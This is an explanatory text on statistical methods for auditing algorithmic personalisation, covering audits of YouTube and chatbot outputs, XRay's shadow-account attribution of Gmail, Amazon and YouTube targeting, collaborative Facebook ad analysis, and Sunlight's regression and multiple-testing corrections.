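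Test accounts are usually a tiny part of an advertiser's audience, so they should influence one another less when the advertiser is a national brand than when it is a local clinic. The browsers that Tschantz and colleagues ran side by side shared no cookies or stored data, so any influence between them probably passed through Google's systems. The team argues that researchers whose statistics assume independent accounts should have to justify the assumption.

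### A recent audit: YouTube in Kyrgyzstan

Many parents in Kyrgyzstan fear that YouTube encourages their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) tested this with automated browsers set to prefer Kyrgyz. The browsers ran on machines inside the country, so the researchers did not need to fake a location. They used each test account only once, so nothing could carry over between runs.

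The first experiment compared Bishkek, the capital, where Russian and Kyrgyz are both common, with Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian. The team ran 232 new accounts in each place at the same time and recorded the first six videos on YouTube's homepage. In Bishkek, Russian and Kyrgyz videos were about equally common. In Kochkor, Russian videos were slightly more common than Kyrgyz ones, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The results did not differ significantly between the two places.

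Running 232 identical accounts measures the noise much better than running a single pair. But the accounts in each place went online through public access points, so the connection could still be a problem. If YouTube located the village's connection in Bishkek, the two groups would look alike no matter how many accounts the team ran.

For searches, the researchers translated 144 popular terms into Russian and Kyrgyz and ran the different versions of each term in parallel. Terms spelled the same in both languages, such as the Cyrillic for "Minecraft", returned far more Russian videos than Kyrgyz ones.

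In a third experiment, accounts watched ten videos and then followed YouTube's recommendations for eight steps. Those that had watched Russian children's videos received mostly Russian recommendations throughout. Those that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos at first received more Kyrgyz videos than any other kind, but by the eighth step English videos and videos without words were both more common than Kyrgyz ones. The exact p-values may be somewhat unreliable because the published regressions count videos and don't include a term for the account that received them.

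The team also tested carry-over as a treatment. Many families share a phone, so to imitate this, some accounts watched ten Kyrgyz videos for adults, paused for five minutes and then watched ten for children. These accounts received more Kyrgyz than Russian or English recommendations at all eight steps. Escher and colleagues therefore suggest that parents who want their children to see more Kyrgyz videos share a device with them.

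### Chatbots and repeated sampling

A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently even if nothing about the user or the system has changed. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the system usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. It repeats this until the answer is complete.

Suppose a chatbot mentions Tesla in 60 per cent of its answers to a question about companies, whoever is asking. If an auditor asks once from each of two identical accounts, there is a 48 per cent chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) that only one answer will mention Tesla, which would look like personalisation.

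To account for random variation, the auditor sends the same prompt many times from each account, starting a new conversation each time, and compares how often each answer appears. With 100 answers, the standard error of the observed rate is about 5 points. With three, the auditor would see Tesla every time or not at all in 28 per cent of cases. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations by AI systems, used three repeats for each of 117 queries under five conditions. Three repeats give little information about any single query, but an average over all 117 is much less noisy.

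Repeating a prompt from one account measures only the variation within that account. The account may be in an A/B test, so the auditor also needs several accounts in each condition.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, applied many of the controls from the search studies to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They compared the chat websites with the API, which programmers use to send prompts directly to a model. They asked every question five times, rotating among several accounts with memory switched off, and used a new browser profile for each round and a new chat for each question. Once all the sessions were ready, their software submitted the prompts within seconds of each other.

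When the same question was run twice on the websites, the answers were either both right or both wrong 94.8 per cent of the time, compared with 96.9 per cent through the API. The wording probably varied more than these figures show, because two different wrong answers count as agreement. On one test of common-sense reasoning, agreement for GPT-5.4 Thinking was 77.5 per cent on the website and 95.9 per cent through the API. Accuracy also averaged 3.4 points lower on the websites, so the channel can change the answers. The team could not rule out hidden A/B tests.

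For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts. They also sent the prompts repeatedly through the API, with no user history. When the prompt asked for five companies, Tesla appeared in 93 per cent of the API's answers but only 35 per cent of the users'. Random sampling is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. But the two groups of answers came through different channels, user accounts and the API, so the gap does not isolate the effect of personalisation.

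The researchers also ran a comparison entirely through the API. They gave the models 514 exam questions ten times with no history, and then once for each of ten simulated users, adding either an old conversation or a description of the user to the prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower for every simulated user than in any of the runs without a history. Because the ten repeats measure how much scores vary by chance, this is good evidence that personal context can change a model's answers. It is weaker evidence about the products, which may store and use personal information differently.

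A better-controlled audit would run entirely on the chat website. It would give one set of accounts a particular history and another set a neutral history, then ask every account the same question many times. Differences among accounts with the same history would indicate the level of noise, and only differences between the two sets beyond that level would count as personalisation.

### What randomisation removes and what it leaves

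Random assignment turns pre-existing differences between accounts, such as their age or A/B group, into noise that a permutation test allows for. When each condition has many accounts, those in the same condition also serve as twins for one another.

Randomisation does not remove differences that the auditor introduces between the groups afterwards. Suppose an auditor assigns 100 accounts at random, then runs all the treated ones on one computer and all the controls on another. If the platform locates the first computer in Britain and the second elsewhere, the groups will differ sharply and the p-value will be tiny, but the computer will have caused the difference, not the treatment. The same problem arises if the two groups always run at different hours or in different browsers. Datta and colleagues warn against comparing an account created with Firefox to one created with Internet Explorer,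 because Google can detect the browser.

Auditors can solve this by also assigning computers, network addresses and starting times at random, or by running equal numbers of treated and control accounts on every computer. Twin accounts need to be assigned the same way. If twins share a computer while treated and control accounts run on different ones, auditors will underestimate the noise and mistake the computer's effect for personalisation.

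## Tracing an output to one or a few of many inputs

Suppose someone with 50 emails in a mailbox sees an advertisement for a loan and wants to know which email triggered it. Each email can be present or absent in a test account, so testing every combination would take 2⁵⁰ accounts, or about 10¹⁵, which is more than any auditor can open.

If the advertisement responds to at most two emails, the auditor has only 1,275 conditions to test, made up of 50 single emails and 1,225 pairs. Allowing for groups of three raises the total to 20,875. Even testing one email at a time takes at least 50 accounts, and usually more, because an advertising system does not show an advertisement to every account that qualifies for it. If 70 per cent of qualifying accounts see it, the auditor needs three accounts per email, or 150 in all, to reduce the risk of missing it to about 3 per cent (0.3³ = 0.027). Accounts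 also cost money. Opening a Google account, for example, meant buying a new phone number (Ducoffe, Lécuyer and colleagues, 2015, *Web Transparency for Complex Targeting*).

### Placing every input at random

*XRay* (Lécuyer, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2014) introduced a tool that tests all 50 emails at once with about two dozen accounts. It uses shadow accounts, which are test accounts that each hold a subset of another account's data. The tool copies each email into each shadow account with a fixed probability. If that probability is one half, each shadow account gets a different mixture of about 25 emails. XRay then reloads the pages of every account and records the advertisements.

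Each shadow account takes part in 50 experiments at once, one for each email. For an email about an overdue bill, the accounts that hold it are the treated group and the rest are the controls. For an email about a holiday, the same accounts split differently. Since XRay places each email independently of the others, the other 49 emails are spread across both groups by chance and act as noise.

The simpler of XRay's two methods is the set-intersection algorithm. For each advertisement, it goes through three steps:

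1. It lists the active accounts, meaning the shadow accounts that saw the advertisement at least once. If there are too few, it stops.
2. For each email, it works out the share of active accounts that hold it, and keeps the emails whose share is above a threshold, such as 90 per cent.
3. It checks that the share of active accounts holding all of these emails together is also above the threshold. If so, it reports them as the combination that triggered the advertisement. Otherwise it reports no targeting.

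The last step matters because two emails can each be in 90 per cent of the active accounts while only 80 per cent hold both.

The minimum in the first step guards against coincidence. With three active accounts, an email unrelated to the advertisement has a one in eight chance of being in all three, so about six of the 49 unrelated emails would match by chance. With ten active accounts, the chance for each email falls to 1 in 1,024, and a coincidental match would occur for only about one advertisement in 20.

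### From matching accounts to probabilities

The best threshold differs from one service to another, and the auditor has to find it by trial and error. XRay's second method is a Bayesian calculation that sets its own parameters. It asks how probable the observed pattern would be if a given email had triggered the advertisement, and repeats this for every email and for the possibility that none of them did. It uses three probabilities:

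- p_in is the coverage, the probability that an account holding the targeted input sees the output at least once.
- p_out is the probability that an account without that input sees it anyway.
- p_∅ is the probability that an account sees an output that responds to none of the inputs.

If email Dᵢ triggered the advertisement, the probability of the observations x is

P(x | Dᵢ) = p_in^a × (1 − p_in)^b × p_out^c × (1 − p_out)^d

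Here a is the number of accounts that hold the email and saw the advertisement, and b is the number that hold it and did not. Among the accounts without the email, c saw the advertisement and d did not. If no email triggered it, s accounts saw it and m missed it, the probability is

P(x | D_∅) = p_∅^s × (1 − p_∅)^m

An account counts once, whether it saw the advertisement once or a hundred times.

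Take six shadow accounts, two emails and the values from which XRay starts, p_in = 0.7, p_out = 0.01 and p_∅ = 0.1.

| Account | Holds D1 | Holds D2 | Saw the advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | no |
| 6 | no | no | no |

Four accounts hold D1, and three of them saw the advertisement. Neither of the other two did. The three likelihoods are

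D1: 0.7³ × 0.3 × 0.99² ≈ 0.101

D2: 0.7² × 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.99² ≈ 0.0014

No targeting: 0.1³ × 0.9³ ≈ 0.0007

If all three explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability of D1 is 0.101 divided by the sum of the three likelihoods, or about 98 per cent.

Most of the evidence against D2 comes from Account 3, which saw the advertisement without holding the email. Under the model, that happens in only one account in a hundred. Account 4 counts against D1 because it held the email but did not see the advertisement. The penalty is small, because with a coverage of 0.7 this happens in three accounts out of ten.

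The 98 per cent figure also depends on having only two emails. If a third email were in the same four accounts as D1, it would have the same likelihood, and each of the two would have a probability of about 49 per cent. With 50 emails and six accounts, some other email would match D1's pattern more often than not.

XRay starts with arbitrary values for the three probabilities, uses them to attribute every advertisement it has collected, and recalculates the probabilities from those attributions. It repeats this until the values stop changing. This is convenient, but the estimates depend on earlier attributions, so many wrong attributions at the start could produce the wrong parameters for a service.

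Gmail displayed advertisements beside whichever email was open, so XRay also counts how often each advertisement appeared next to each email and calculates a second score from those counts in a similar way. Its final score is the average of the two. Lécuyer and colleagues call targeting based on the open email contextual, and targeting based on the account's contents behavioural.

### Why the number of accounts grows slowly

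Lécuyer and colleagues prove that C × ln(N) shadow accounts are enough to identify, with probability 1 − ε, which of N inputs are behind a targeted output. Here ε is the risk of error that the auditor accepts. The constant C grows in proportion to r·2ʳ × log(1/ε), where r is the largest number of inputs that can act together.

The number of accounts needed grows with the logarithm of the number of emails because each extra active account halves the number of emails expected to appear in every active account by chance. Doubling the mailbox from 50 emails to 100 doubles these coincidences, so one more active account is enough to offset the increase. If XRay copies each email into half the accounts and coverage is 70 per cent, about 35 per cent of the shadow accounts will be active. Ten active accounts then require about 29 shadow accounts, and 11 require about 31. A mailbox of 1,000 emails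 needs only 15 active accounts, or about 43 shadow accounts, to keep coincidences at least as rare. These figures are averages that ignore stray showings, so a real audit would need more accounts.

Testing combinations of emails requires far more extra accounts than testing additional emails. The number of accounts needed scales with the factor r·2ʳ, where r is the number of emails in the combination. This factor is 2 for a single email, 8 for a pair, 24 for a group of three and 160 for a group of five. If XRay copies each email into half the accounts, only a quarter of them hold both emails of a given pair, and an eighth hold all three of a given trio. Most of the accounts are then controls, so the auditor has to create many more to get enough that hold the whole combination.

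When each account gives only a yes or a no, any method needs at least about log₂ N accounts to identify one targeted input among N. Five answers can distinguish at most 32 possibilities, so 50 emails require at least six accounts, even on a service that never misses an advertisement or shows a stray one. *Vers une plus grande transparence du Web* (Chaintreau, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2015), a short French paper from the same team, models a real service as a noisy oracle, to which the auditor submits a set of inputs and gets back a yes or a no that is sometimes wrong. It shows that a number of accounts proportional to log N is still enough to identify a single targeted input.

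The proofs apply to set intersection. The team could not easily extend them to the Bayesian method, so the evidence that it scales equally well comes from experiments.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The theorem requires p_out to be smaller than p_in, meaning that accounts without the targeted email see the advertisement less often than accounts with it. Lécuyer and colleagues call this the bounded noise hypothesis, and they warn that it could fail on a social network that chooses advertisements based on what a user's friends like. A shadow account with no posts about running might have ten friends who run, and so see as many advertisements for running shoes as an account full of such posts. They suggest giving all the shadow accounts the same friends, or copies of those friends.

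Each account's result must also be independent of the other accounts and of the time of collection. This does not hold if an advertiser's daily budget runs out partway through. The Bayesian method also assumes that coverage is the same for every advertisement. Suppose the usual coverage is 70 per cent, but a small advertiser can afford to reach only 20 per cent of the accounts that qualify. Five of an auditor's ten shadow accounts hold the targeted email, and only one of the ten, which holds that email, sees the advertisement. With the parameters used above, the likelihood of this result is about 0.005 if the advertisement targets that email and 0.039 if it is untargeted. XRay would therefore classify the advertisement as untargeted, although the only account that saw it held the targeted email.

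XRay looks for one email or a small combination that triggers an output, but a service may instead target a trait it infers from many emails. Suppose a user has 30 emails about school runs and birthday parties. A service could infer from any handful of them that the user is probably a parent. When XRay copies half of the user's emails into each shadow account, nearly every account gets about 15 of the 30, which is enough for the service to show it the same advertisements for family holidays. XRay then can't trace the advertisements to particular emails, because they appear whether or not an account contains any given one. Lécuyer and colleagues say the underlying method could detect this coarser targeting, but the tool would need significant changes.

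The proof also assumes that adding an input never removes an output. The team reasons that a person with more interests is relevant to more advertisers. But a wedding planner, for example, might exclude anyone who writes about divorce. Half of the shadow accounts with the wedding email would also hold the divorce email, so the coverage of the wedding email would appear to fall from 70 per cent to about 35 per cent. XRay might still name the wedding email, but it would not report that the divorce email had blocked the advertisement, because it looks only for emails that are present in the active accounts, not for ones that are missing. Competition for space can have a similar effect, because a page has room for only a few advertisements and each additional email may attract others that displace the first.

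### Combinations and the detection limit

An advertiser could aim at people who have written about both debt and gambling, or about both divorce and moving house. Either pair is enough, so the rule has the form (A and B) or (C and D). Ducoffe and colleagues prove that an auditor can detect such targeting, and identify the emails involved, with a number of observations that still grows only as ln(N). The condition is that the ratio p_out/p_in stays below a bound, which gets stricter as the rule gets more complicated. The appendix to the *XRay* paper works out the bound for several cases:

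| Form of the rule | p_out/p_in must be below |
|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| A and B and C | 1/3 |
| A or B or C | 1/3 |
| (A and B) or (C and D) | 1/9 |
| Three alternatives of three emails each | 1/49 |

Accounts inside an advertisement's target see it with probability p_in, and accounts outside the target see it with probability p_out. If the target is a single email, any difference between the two probabilities is enough in principle to identify that email, although the number of accounts needed grows as the probabilities get closer. If the target is any of three combinations of three emails, p_out must be less than about 2 per cent of p_in.

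Complicated targeting rules tolerate less noise because fewer accounts fall inside the target. Suppose that XRay copies each email into half the accounts and that accounts outside the target see the advertisement a tenth as often as those inside. If a single email triggers the advertisement, half the accounts are in the target, and about 9 per cent of the accounts that see the advertisement are outside it. If the trigger is two emails together, a quarter of the accounts are in the target, and the share outside it rises to 23 per cent. With three emails, it reaches 41 per cent. The auditor can reduce these shares by putting each email into more of the accounts, but irrelevant emails then also appear in more of the accounts that see the advertisement.

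Ducoffe and colleagues describe the bound as the limit beyond which targeting cannot be distinguished from noise. Their two theorems show that the team's algorithms work below the bound, but not that every other method must fail above it. The bound is therefore a more reliable guide to what XRay's approach can detect than to what an advertiser can hide.

In any case, hiding costs the advertiser money. Suppose that 1,000 people in a town of 100,000 match the rule about debt and gambling or divorce and moving, and that the advertiser reaches 70 per cent of them. To get above the bound of 1/9, the advertiser would also have to reach about 7.8 per cent of the other 99,000, which means paying to reach about 7,700 people outside the target as well as the 700 inside it. Ducoffe and colleagues hope to use this trade-off to work out when transparency tools can make predatory targeting unprofitable.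 Advertisers whose target is a large part of the population could hide much more cheaply.

The method reduces the number of accounts needed, but computing time still grows quickly. The number of operations needed to identify a rule with l alternatives of up to r emails each grows roughly as N^(l+r), where N is the total number of emails. With 50 emails, N^(l+r) is about 6 million for two alternatives of up to two emails and 16 billion for three alternatives of up to three. This trade-off usually suits an auditor because computers are cheap to run and new accounts are hard to get.

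### Tests on Gmail, Amazon and YouTube

Lécuyer and colleagues tested XRay on a case where they knew the answer. They bought four Google advertisements aimed at the keywords Chaldean poetry, steampunk, cosplay and falconry, put one email about each subject into a mailbox, and ran the tool. XRay matched each advertisement to the right email. Each advertisement appeared in 13 shadow accounts, all of which contained the matching email. The test was easy because the subjects were so unusual that the other emails were unlikely to attract the same advertisements.

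In the harder tests, which used other people's advertisements and recommendations, the team measured recall (the share of actually targeted outputs that XRay traced to the right input) and precision (the share of XRay's attributions that were correct). A tool that attributes an output to an email only when the evidence is conclusive will have high precision and low recall.

In one Gmail experiment, the main account contained 20 emails on different subjects and received 193 different advertisements. The team judged that 121 of these were targeted, and XRay identified 109 of those, a recall of 90 per cent. XRay made 15 attributions only from the emails that were open and 24 only by comparing accounts, so its two calculations complemented each other. With 16 shadow accounts, recall was above 85 per cent and precision above 84 per cent. Increasing the number of accounts to 100 improved recall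 by only 1.9 per cent. With 20 inputs, XRay exceeded 90 per cent on both measures using 8 accounts on Amazon and 12 on YouTube.

The team then varied the number of inputs and looked for the number of accounts beyond which adding more made little difference. On Gmail, this number rose from 8 to 21 as the number of emails rose from 2 to 51. A 32-fold increase in inputs required about six times as many accounts on Amazon and about eight times as many on YouTube. If the number of accounts were exactly proportional to the logarithm of the number of inputs, it would rise sixfold between 2 inputs and 64, so the results are close to the theory. With these numbers of accounts, recall and precision were above 80 per cent. Amazon needed only two accounts for two products, compared with eight for two emails on Gmail, because a recommended product reached more of the accounts that qualified for it than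 a targeted advertisement did.

The accuracy figures are only as reliable as the answers the team checked XRay's results against. Amazon's "Why recommended?" link named the product in the user's wish list that had led to the recommendation, and YouTube also explained its recommendations. A high score for these two services means that XRay's results matched the company's explanations. Gmail's explanations were too vague to use, so members of the project labelled most of the advertisements by hand, a procedure that Lecuyer, Spahn and colleagues later called extremely prone to error in *Sunlight*. The results for Amazon and YouTube are therefore more convincing.

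Finally, the researchers wrote emails about sensitive subjects to see which advertisements they would attract. An advertisement for shamanic healing by telephone appeared in 16 shadow accounts, all of which held an email about depression. It was shown 117 times, always beside that email. An email containing the words "Enough with this marriage" seems to have attracted wedding advertisements. One of these, for beach weddings in Maui, appeared in seven accounts, all of which held the email. But the email was open in only 2 of the advertisement's 728 showings, so an auditor who recorded only which email was open would have missed the connection.

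Lécuyer and colleagues chose these cases for their especially high scores, and they caution that some of the correlations may not reflect targeting. In the wedding case, the system or the advertiser's keywords seem to have matched the word "marriage" without regard to its context.

### When inputs overlap

Those tests used inputs from different categories. But a real mailbox may contain several emails about the same holiday, so an account that lacks one of them will often still see the same advertisements because of another.

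Suppose three emails about the Caribbean each attract the same cruise advertisement, and XRay copies each email into half the shadow accounts. Three quarters of the accounts that lack the first email hold at least one of the other two, so p_out for the first email rises from 0.01 to about 0.53, while p_in stays at 0.7. Set intersection does no better. If there are no stray showings, each Caribbean email is in about 57 per cent of the accounts that saw the advertisement, and an email about plumbing is in 50 per cent. No threshold could reliably separate the two, so XRay would probably report the advertisement as untargeted.

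The effect in practice was severe. On Amazon, recall fell from 97 per cent with distinct products to 30 per cent with overlapping ones.

XRay deals with this by putting similar inputs into the same shadow accounts and treating them as a group. It measures similarity by the outputs the service shows beside each input. Each input gets a list of how many times each output appeared beside it, and the distance between two lists is the ordinary straight-line distance. For example, if a cruise advertisement and a hotel advertisement appeared 30 and 10 times beside one email, 28 and 12 times beside a second, and 0 and 2 times beside a third, the first two emails are about 3 apart and the first and third about 31. XRay would group the first two. The method doesn't use the emails' content, so the same code works for products and could work for videos.

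The team tested this grouping on Amazon with 18 products, three from each of six categories. XRay grouped them all correctly except the shoes, which belonged with a helmet and pedals in the sports category. With ten shadow accounts, grouping raised recall from 30 to 93 per cent and precision from 34 to 88 per cent. The Gmail test used a mailbox of 30 emails, including several exact copies. Recall was only 48 per cent without grouping, even with 35 accounts, but close to 70 per cent with grouping and 16 accounts.

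Exact copies are the easiest inputs to group, so the Amazon experiment is better evidence about ordinary use. Grouping also makes the result less specific. XRay can trace the cruise advertisement to the Caribbean emails as a group, but not to a particular one. An auditor who wants to know which email led to the advertisement, perhaps because one of them also mentions an illness, would need a further experiment that separates them.

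### Using real accounts instead

Chaintreau and colleagues hoped that cooperation between real users would eventually replace shadow accounts, which are costly to create. Gkiouzepi, Andreou and colleagues (2023) tried something similar on Facebook in *Collaborative Ad Transparency*. They recruited 420 users in Brazil, who installed a browser extension that recorded the advertisements they saw and the interests Facebook had listed for them. The researchers then bought advertisements aimed at people with two particular interests, so they knew which pair their analysis should identify. The 322 available interests formed 51,681 possible pairs.

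Their method resembles XRay's Bayesian calculation with p_out set to zero. It takes the interests shared by all recipients of an advertisement, forms every possible pair of them, and calculates each pair's likelihood. A pair scores well if few other volunteers had both interests but did not receive the advertisement.

Of the 45 campaigns that reached at least three volunteers, the method found the right pair of interests in 17. When at least ten volunteers had received the advertisement, it was right 65 per cent of the time. It failed in all 16 campaigns aimed at a single city, where the median number of recipients was four. Picking one pair out of thousands is difficult, so 65 per cent is a good result. It may slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because in 86 of 1,021 cases Facebook's list for a recipient lacked one or both of the targeted interests, and the researchers added what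 was missing before running the analysis.

Real users are harder to work with than shadow accounts because their interests are correlated. The median volunteer had 125 of the 322 interests, so the recipients of an advertisement often shared many that had nothing to do with it. In simulations of the same campaigns with volunteers drawn at random from an artificial population, accuracy was 86 per cent for advertisements with ten or more recipients. It fell to 74 per cent when the simulated volunteers were as unrepresentative as the real ones. XRay avoids the problem of correlated interests because it places the emails itself, so two unrelated emails end up in the same accounts only by chance.

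Volunteers may still be useful where platforms explain too little. Gkiouzepi and colleagues cite reports that Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" feature showed only one of the many criteria an advertiser might have used. An auditor who checked a tool against such explanations could therefore count a correct answer as wrong.

### Why viewing histories are harder

The logarithmic saving depends on treating an account's inputs as an unordered set. That is reasonable for a wish list, but in a video app, what an account watched last may matter more than what it watched first, just as a Google search for "hawaii" in 2012 changed the results of the next search. XRay does not distinguish between the roughly 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders in which an account could watch the same 50 videos.

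Suppose an app recommends an extreme diet to accounts that watched a weight-loss video and later a fitness video, but not to accounts that watched them in the opposite order. If every shadow account watches its videos in random order, only about half of the accounts that have seen both will have watched them in the order that triggers the recommendation. If 70 per cent of that half receive it, the auditor will measure a coverage of only 35 per cent among all accounts that saw both videos. XRay's approach might still identify the pair, but the auditor would not learn that the order matters and would probably attribute the missing recommendations to chance.

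The estimate of how many accounts are needed does not apply when "A before B" is counted as an input. Its proof relies on the auditor placing each input independently, which is impossible here because an account that watches A before B and B before C has also watched A before C. If the estimate did apply, covering the 2,450 ordered pairs of fifty videos would take only about twice as many accounts as covering the videos themselves, since ln(2,450) is about twice ln(50). Patterns of three videos in a row add another 117,600 possibilities.

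Tracing outputs to inputs is harder in feeds than in email. An auditor can copy any email into any account, but a test account scrolling through a feed can play only the videos the app offers, which depend on what it has played before. New videos may also displace the influence of old ones, so adding an input can remove an output. The inputs are also less clear-cut, because an account can play two seconds of a video or all of it twice, whereas an email is either in the mailbox or not.

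XRay did well at identifying which watched video had led to a YouTube recommendation, but that test did not account for the order in which videos were watched. An auditor can hold the order fixed by opening videos directly, playing them in the same sequence in every account and varying only which ones each account skips. The number of accounts needed still grows only logarithmically with the number of videos. The result then applies only to that sequence, and testing another requires a new set of accounts.

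## Testing thousands of possible links without false findings

An auditor who checks enough inputs against enough outputs will find links that do not exist. In autumn 2014, Lecuyer and colleagues placed 327 emails at random in 119 Gmail accounts, so that each account held about a fifth of them. On one day of the study, Gmail showed the accounts 4,099 different advertisements, which makes about 1.3 million pairs of an email and an advertisement. Even if no email had affected any advertisement, testing every pair at the usual 5 per cent threshold could have produced up to 67,000 significant results.

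Some of the false links would look perfect. For roughly one in ten of the advertisements that appear in exactly five accounts, all five accounts would happen to contain the same irrelevant email.

XRay does not show how reliable any single attribution is, because its proofs cover only its overall accuracy as the number of inputs grows. AdFisher gives a p-value, but Datta and colleagues test one input at a time, so checking 300 emails separately would take 300 experiments. XRay's developers built Sunlight to test many inputs at once and give a p-value for each link.

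### Proposing a rule for each advertisement

Sunlight first splits the accounts at random into a training set and a testing set. Like AdFisher, it looks for links in the training set and checks them in the testing set, a procedure called sample splitting. Without the split, an auditor would choose the email that best fits an advertisement and then test it on the same accounts used to choose it, so a chance match could pass the test.

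In the first stage, Sunlight uses regression to predict from an account's emails whether it will see a given advertisement. The default is logistic regression, which in its basic form is

P(account sees the advertisement) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d))

Here d is the number of emails, and xᵢ is 1 if the account holds email i and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ shows how strongly that email is associated with the advertisement.

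Ordinary regression fails when there are more emails than accounts, because many different sets of weights fit the data equally well. Sparse regression adds a penalty proportional to |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|, which pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. This makes sense if only a few emails matter for each advertisement. The linear version of the method then needs a number of accounts that grows as k × log d, where d is the number of emails and k is the number that matter. XRay's requirement also grows logarithmically with the number of emails. The same accounts can be used for every advertisement.

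An auditor using the linear version can also add variables for things they did not control, such as the time of day. Otherwise, Sunlight might link an email to an advertisement aimed at office workers only because the accounts holding that email happened to collect their data during working hours.

The second stage turns the weights into a readable rule, because a sum of weights is of little use to a journalist. The rule has the form "any of these inputs", such as "accounts that hold the email about skiing or the one about snowboarding". Sunlight ranks the emails by weight, tries the first one alone, then the first two, and so on, and keeps the longest rule that still predicts the training data well enough. If the first email alone predicts badly, Sunlight proposes no link for that advertisement.

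Ranking the emails first saves a lot of computing, since 327 emails form about 5.8 million groups of three. However, Sunlight uses only "or" rules, so it is not designed to find an advertisement shown only to accounts with emails about both debt and gambling.

Auditors have to translate a set of weights into a simpler rule before testing, because a low p-value for the weights does not carry over to the rule. An auditor who tested the weights and published the rule would be making an untested claim.

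### The exact test

The third stage uses only the testing set. The null hypothesis is that the rule has nothing to do with the advertisement. Because the auditor placed the emails at random, they know exactly how often an account fits a rule by chance. If each email goes into an account with probability α, the probability that the account holds at least one of the k emails in a rule is

α_k = 1 − (1 − α)^k

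Suppose N test accounts saw the advertisement and B of them fit the rule. The p-value is the probability that at least B of the N would fit by chance:

p = Σ (from i = B to N) C(N, i) × α_k^i × (1 − α_k)^(N−i)

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i accounts from N. If no test account saw the advertisement, Sunlight sets the p-value to 1.

In the Gmail study α was 0.2, so an account had a 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 chance of fitting a rule with two emails. If ten test accounts saw an advertisement and nine of them fit the rule, then

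p = 10 × 0.36⁹ × 0.64 + 0.36¹⁰ ≈ 0.0007

If the rule had contained only one email and nine of the ten accounts had held it, the p-value would have been about 0.000004. Longer rules need stronger evidence because more accounts fit them by chance.

The number of accounts that saw the advertisement limits how small the p-value can be. If ten accounts saw it, typically about three of them will be in the testing set. Even if all three hold the email, the p-value is 0.2³, or 0.008.

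### Correcting for many tests

Sample splitting cuts the 1.3 million pairs to at most one rule per advertisement, but that can still leave thousands of tests. If an auditor tests 1,000 rules that are all wrong, about 50 could have p-values below 0.05. Geneticists face the same problem when they compare thousands of genes. Dudoit, Shaffer and Boldrick (2003) point out in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Microarray Experiments* that a p-value of 0.01 for one gene among several thousand is no longer a significant finding.

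Sunlight's fourth stage offers two corrections. The stricter one, from *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979), limits the probability of making even one false finding, whichever of the hypotheses are true. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the first by m, the second by m − 1, and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. Every result before that one counts as a finding.

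If 0.0007 (0.000687 before rounding) were the smallest of 1,000 p-values, Holm's correction would multiply it by 1,000, raising it to about 0.69. The auditor would have no findings, even though nine of the ten accounts fit the rule.

The milder correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings reported as significant. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, proved that their version works however the tests depend on one another. This matters for advertisements that compete for the same space. The procedure multiplies the p-value in position k by

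m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m) / k

It then finds the last position at which the result is no more than 0.05, and accepts that p-value and all the smaller ones. With 1,000 tests, the sum in brackets is about 7.49, which gives these multipliers:

| Position in the sorted list | Holm | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 7,485 |
| 8 | 993 | 936 |
| 50 | 951 | 150 |
| 200 | 801 | 37 |

The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, though supposedly milder than Holm's, is much harsher on a single small p-value. It helps only when many p-values are small. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 advertisements each had a p-value of 0.0007. Holm's correction would raise all 200 to about 0.7, so none would be significant. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction would raise them only to about 0.026, so all would be significant. Getting 200 p-values this small would be very unlikely if none of the links were real.

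The choice of correction depends on how the auditor plans to use the results. Benjamini and Yekutieli recommend controlling the false discovery rate when screening for candidates that deserve further study, and controlling the chance of any error when a decision will rest on the current experiment alone. A regulator about to accuse one advertiser needs the second kind of control, because a list with a false discovery rate of 5 per cent may still contain errors, and that advertiser's advertisement could be one of them. Sunlight controls the false discovery rate by default, using the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, because Lecuyer and colleagues intend its findings as a starting point for other investigations.

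### When a confirmed link is causal

Sunlight's test detects a correlation between a rule and an advertisement. If the auditor placed every input independently at random, the correlation reflects a cause, meaning that holding at least one of the emails in the rule makes an account more likely, on average, to see the advertisement. This conclusion would not follow for volunteers' mailboxes, or if two emails always went into the same accounts. In the Gmail study, some accounts already held emails from earlier research, but the team assigned the new emails independently of the old ones.

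The causal claim applies to the whole rule, not to each email in it. Suppose an advertisement for a ski resort is triggered only by an email about skiing, and appears in ten test accounts that all contain that email. The p-value for that email alone is about 0.0000001. If the first two stages have wrongly added an email about cars to the rule, the p-value for "skiing or cars" is still about 0.00004, which may well remain significant after correction for multiple testing. When Lecuyer and colleagues checked results by hand, many of the errors they found were of this kind.

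The test also assumes that the accounts are independent, which may be false when they compete for the same advertisements. AdFisher's permutation test does not need this assumption. Lecuyer and colleagues accept it because tests without it often need much more computing and detect fewer effects. They expect follow-up studies to reveal any serious violations.

Placing emails in accounts at random gives some protection against false findings. An email that affects nobody's advertisements is no more likely to be in accounts that saw a particular advertisement than in accounts that didn't, even if the accounts that saw it resemble each other. But if an email in one account can change what another account sees, the p-value may be wrong, and the link may not reflect the effect of an account's own emails.

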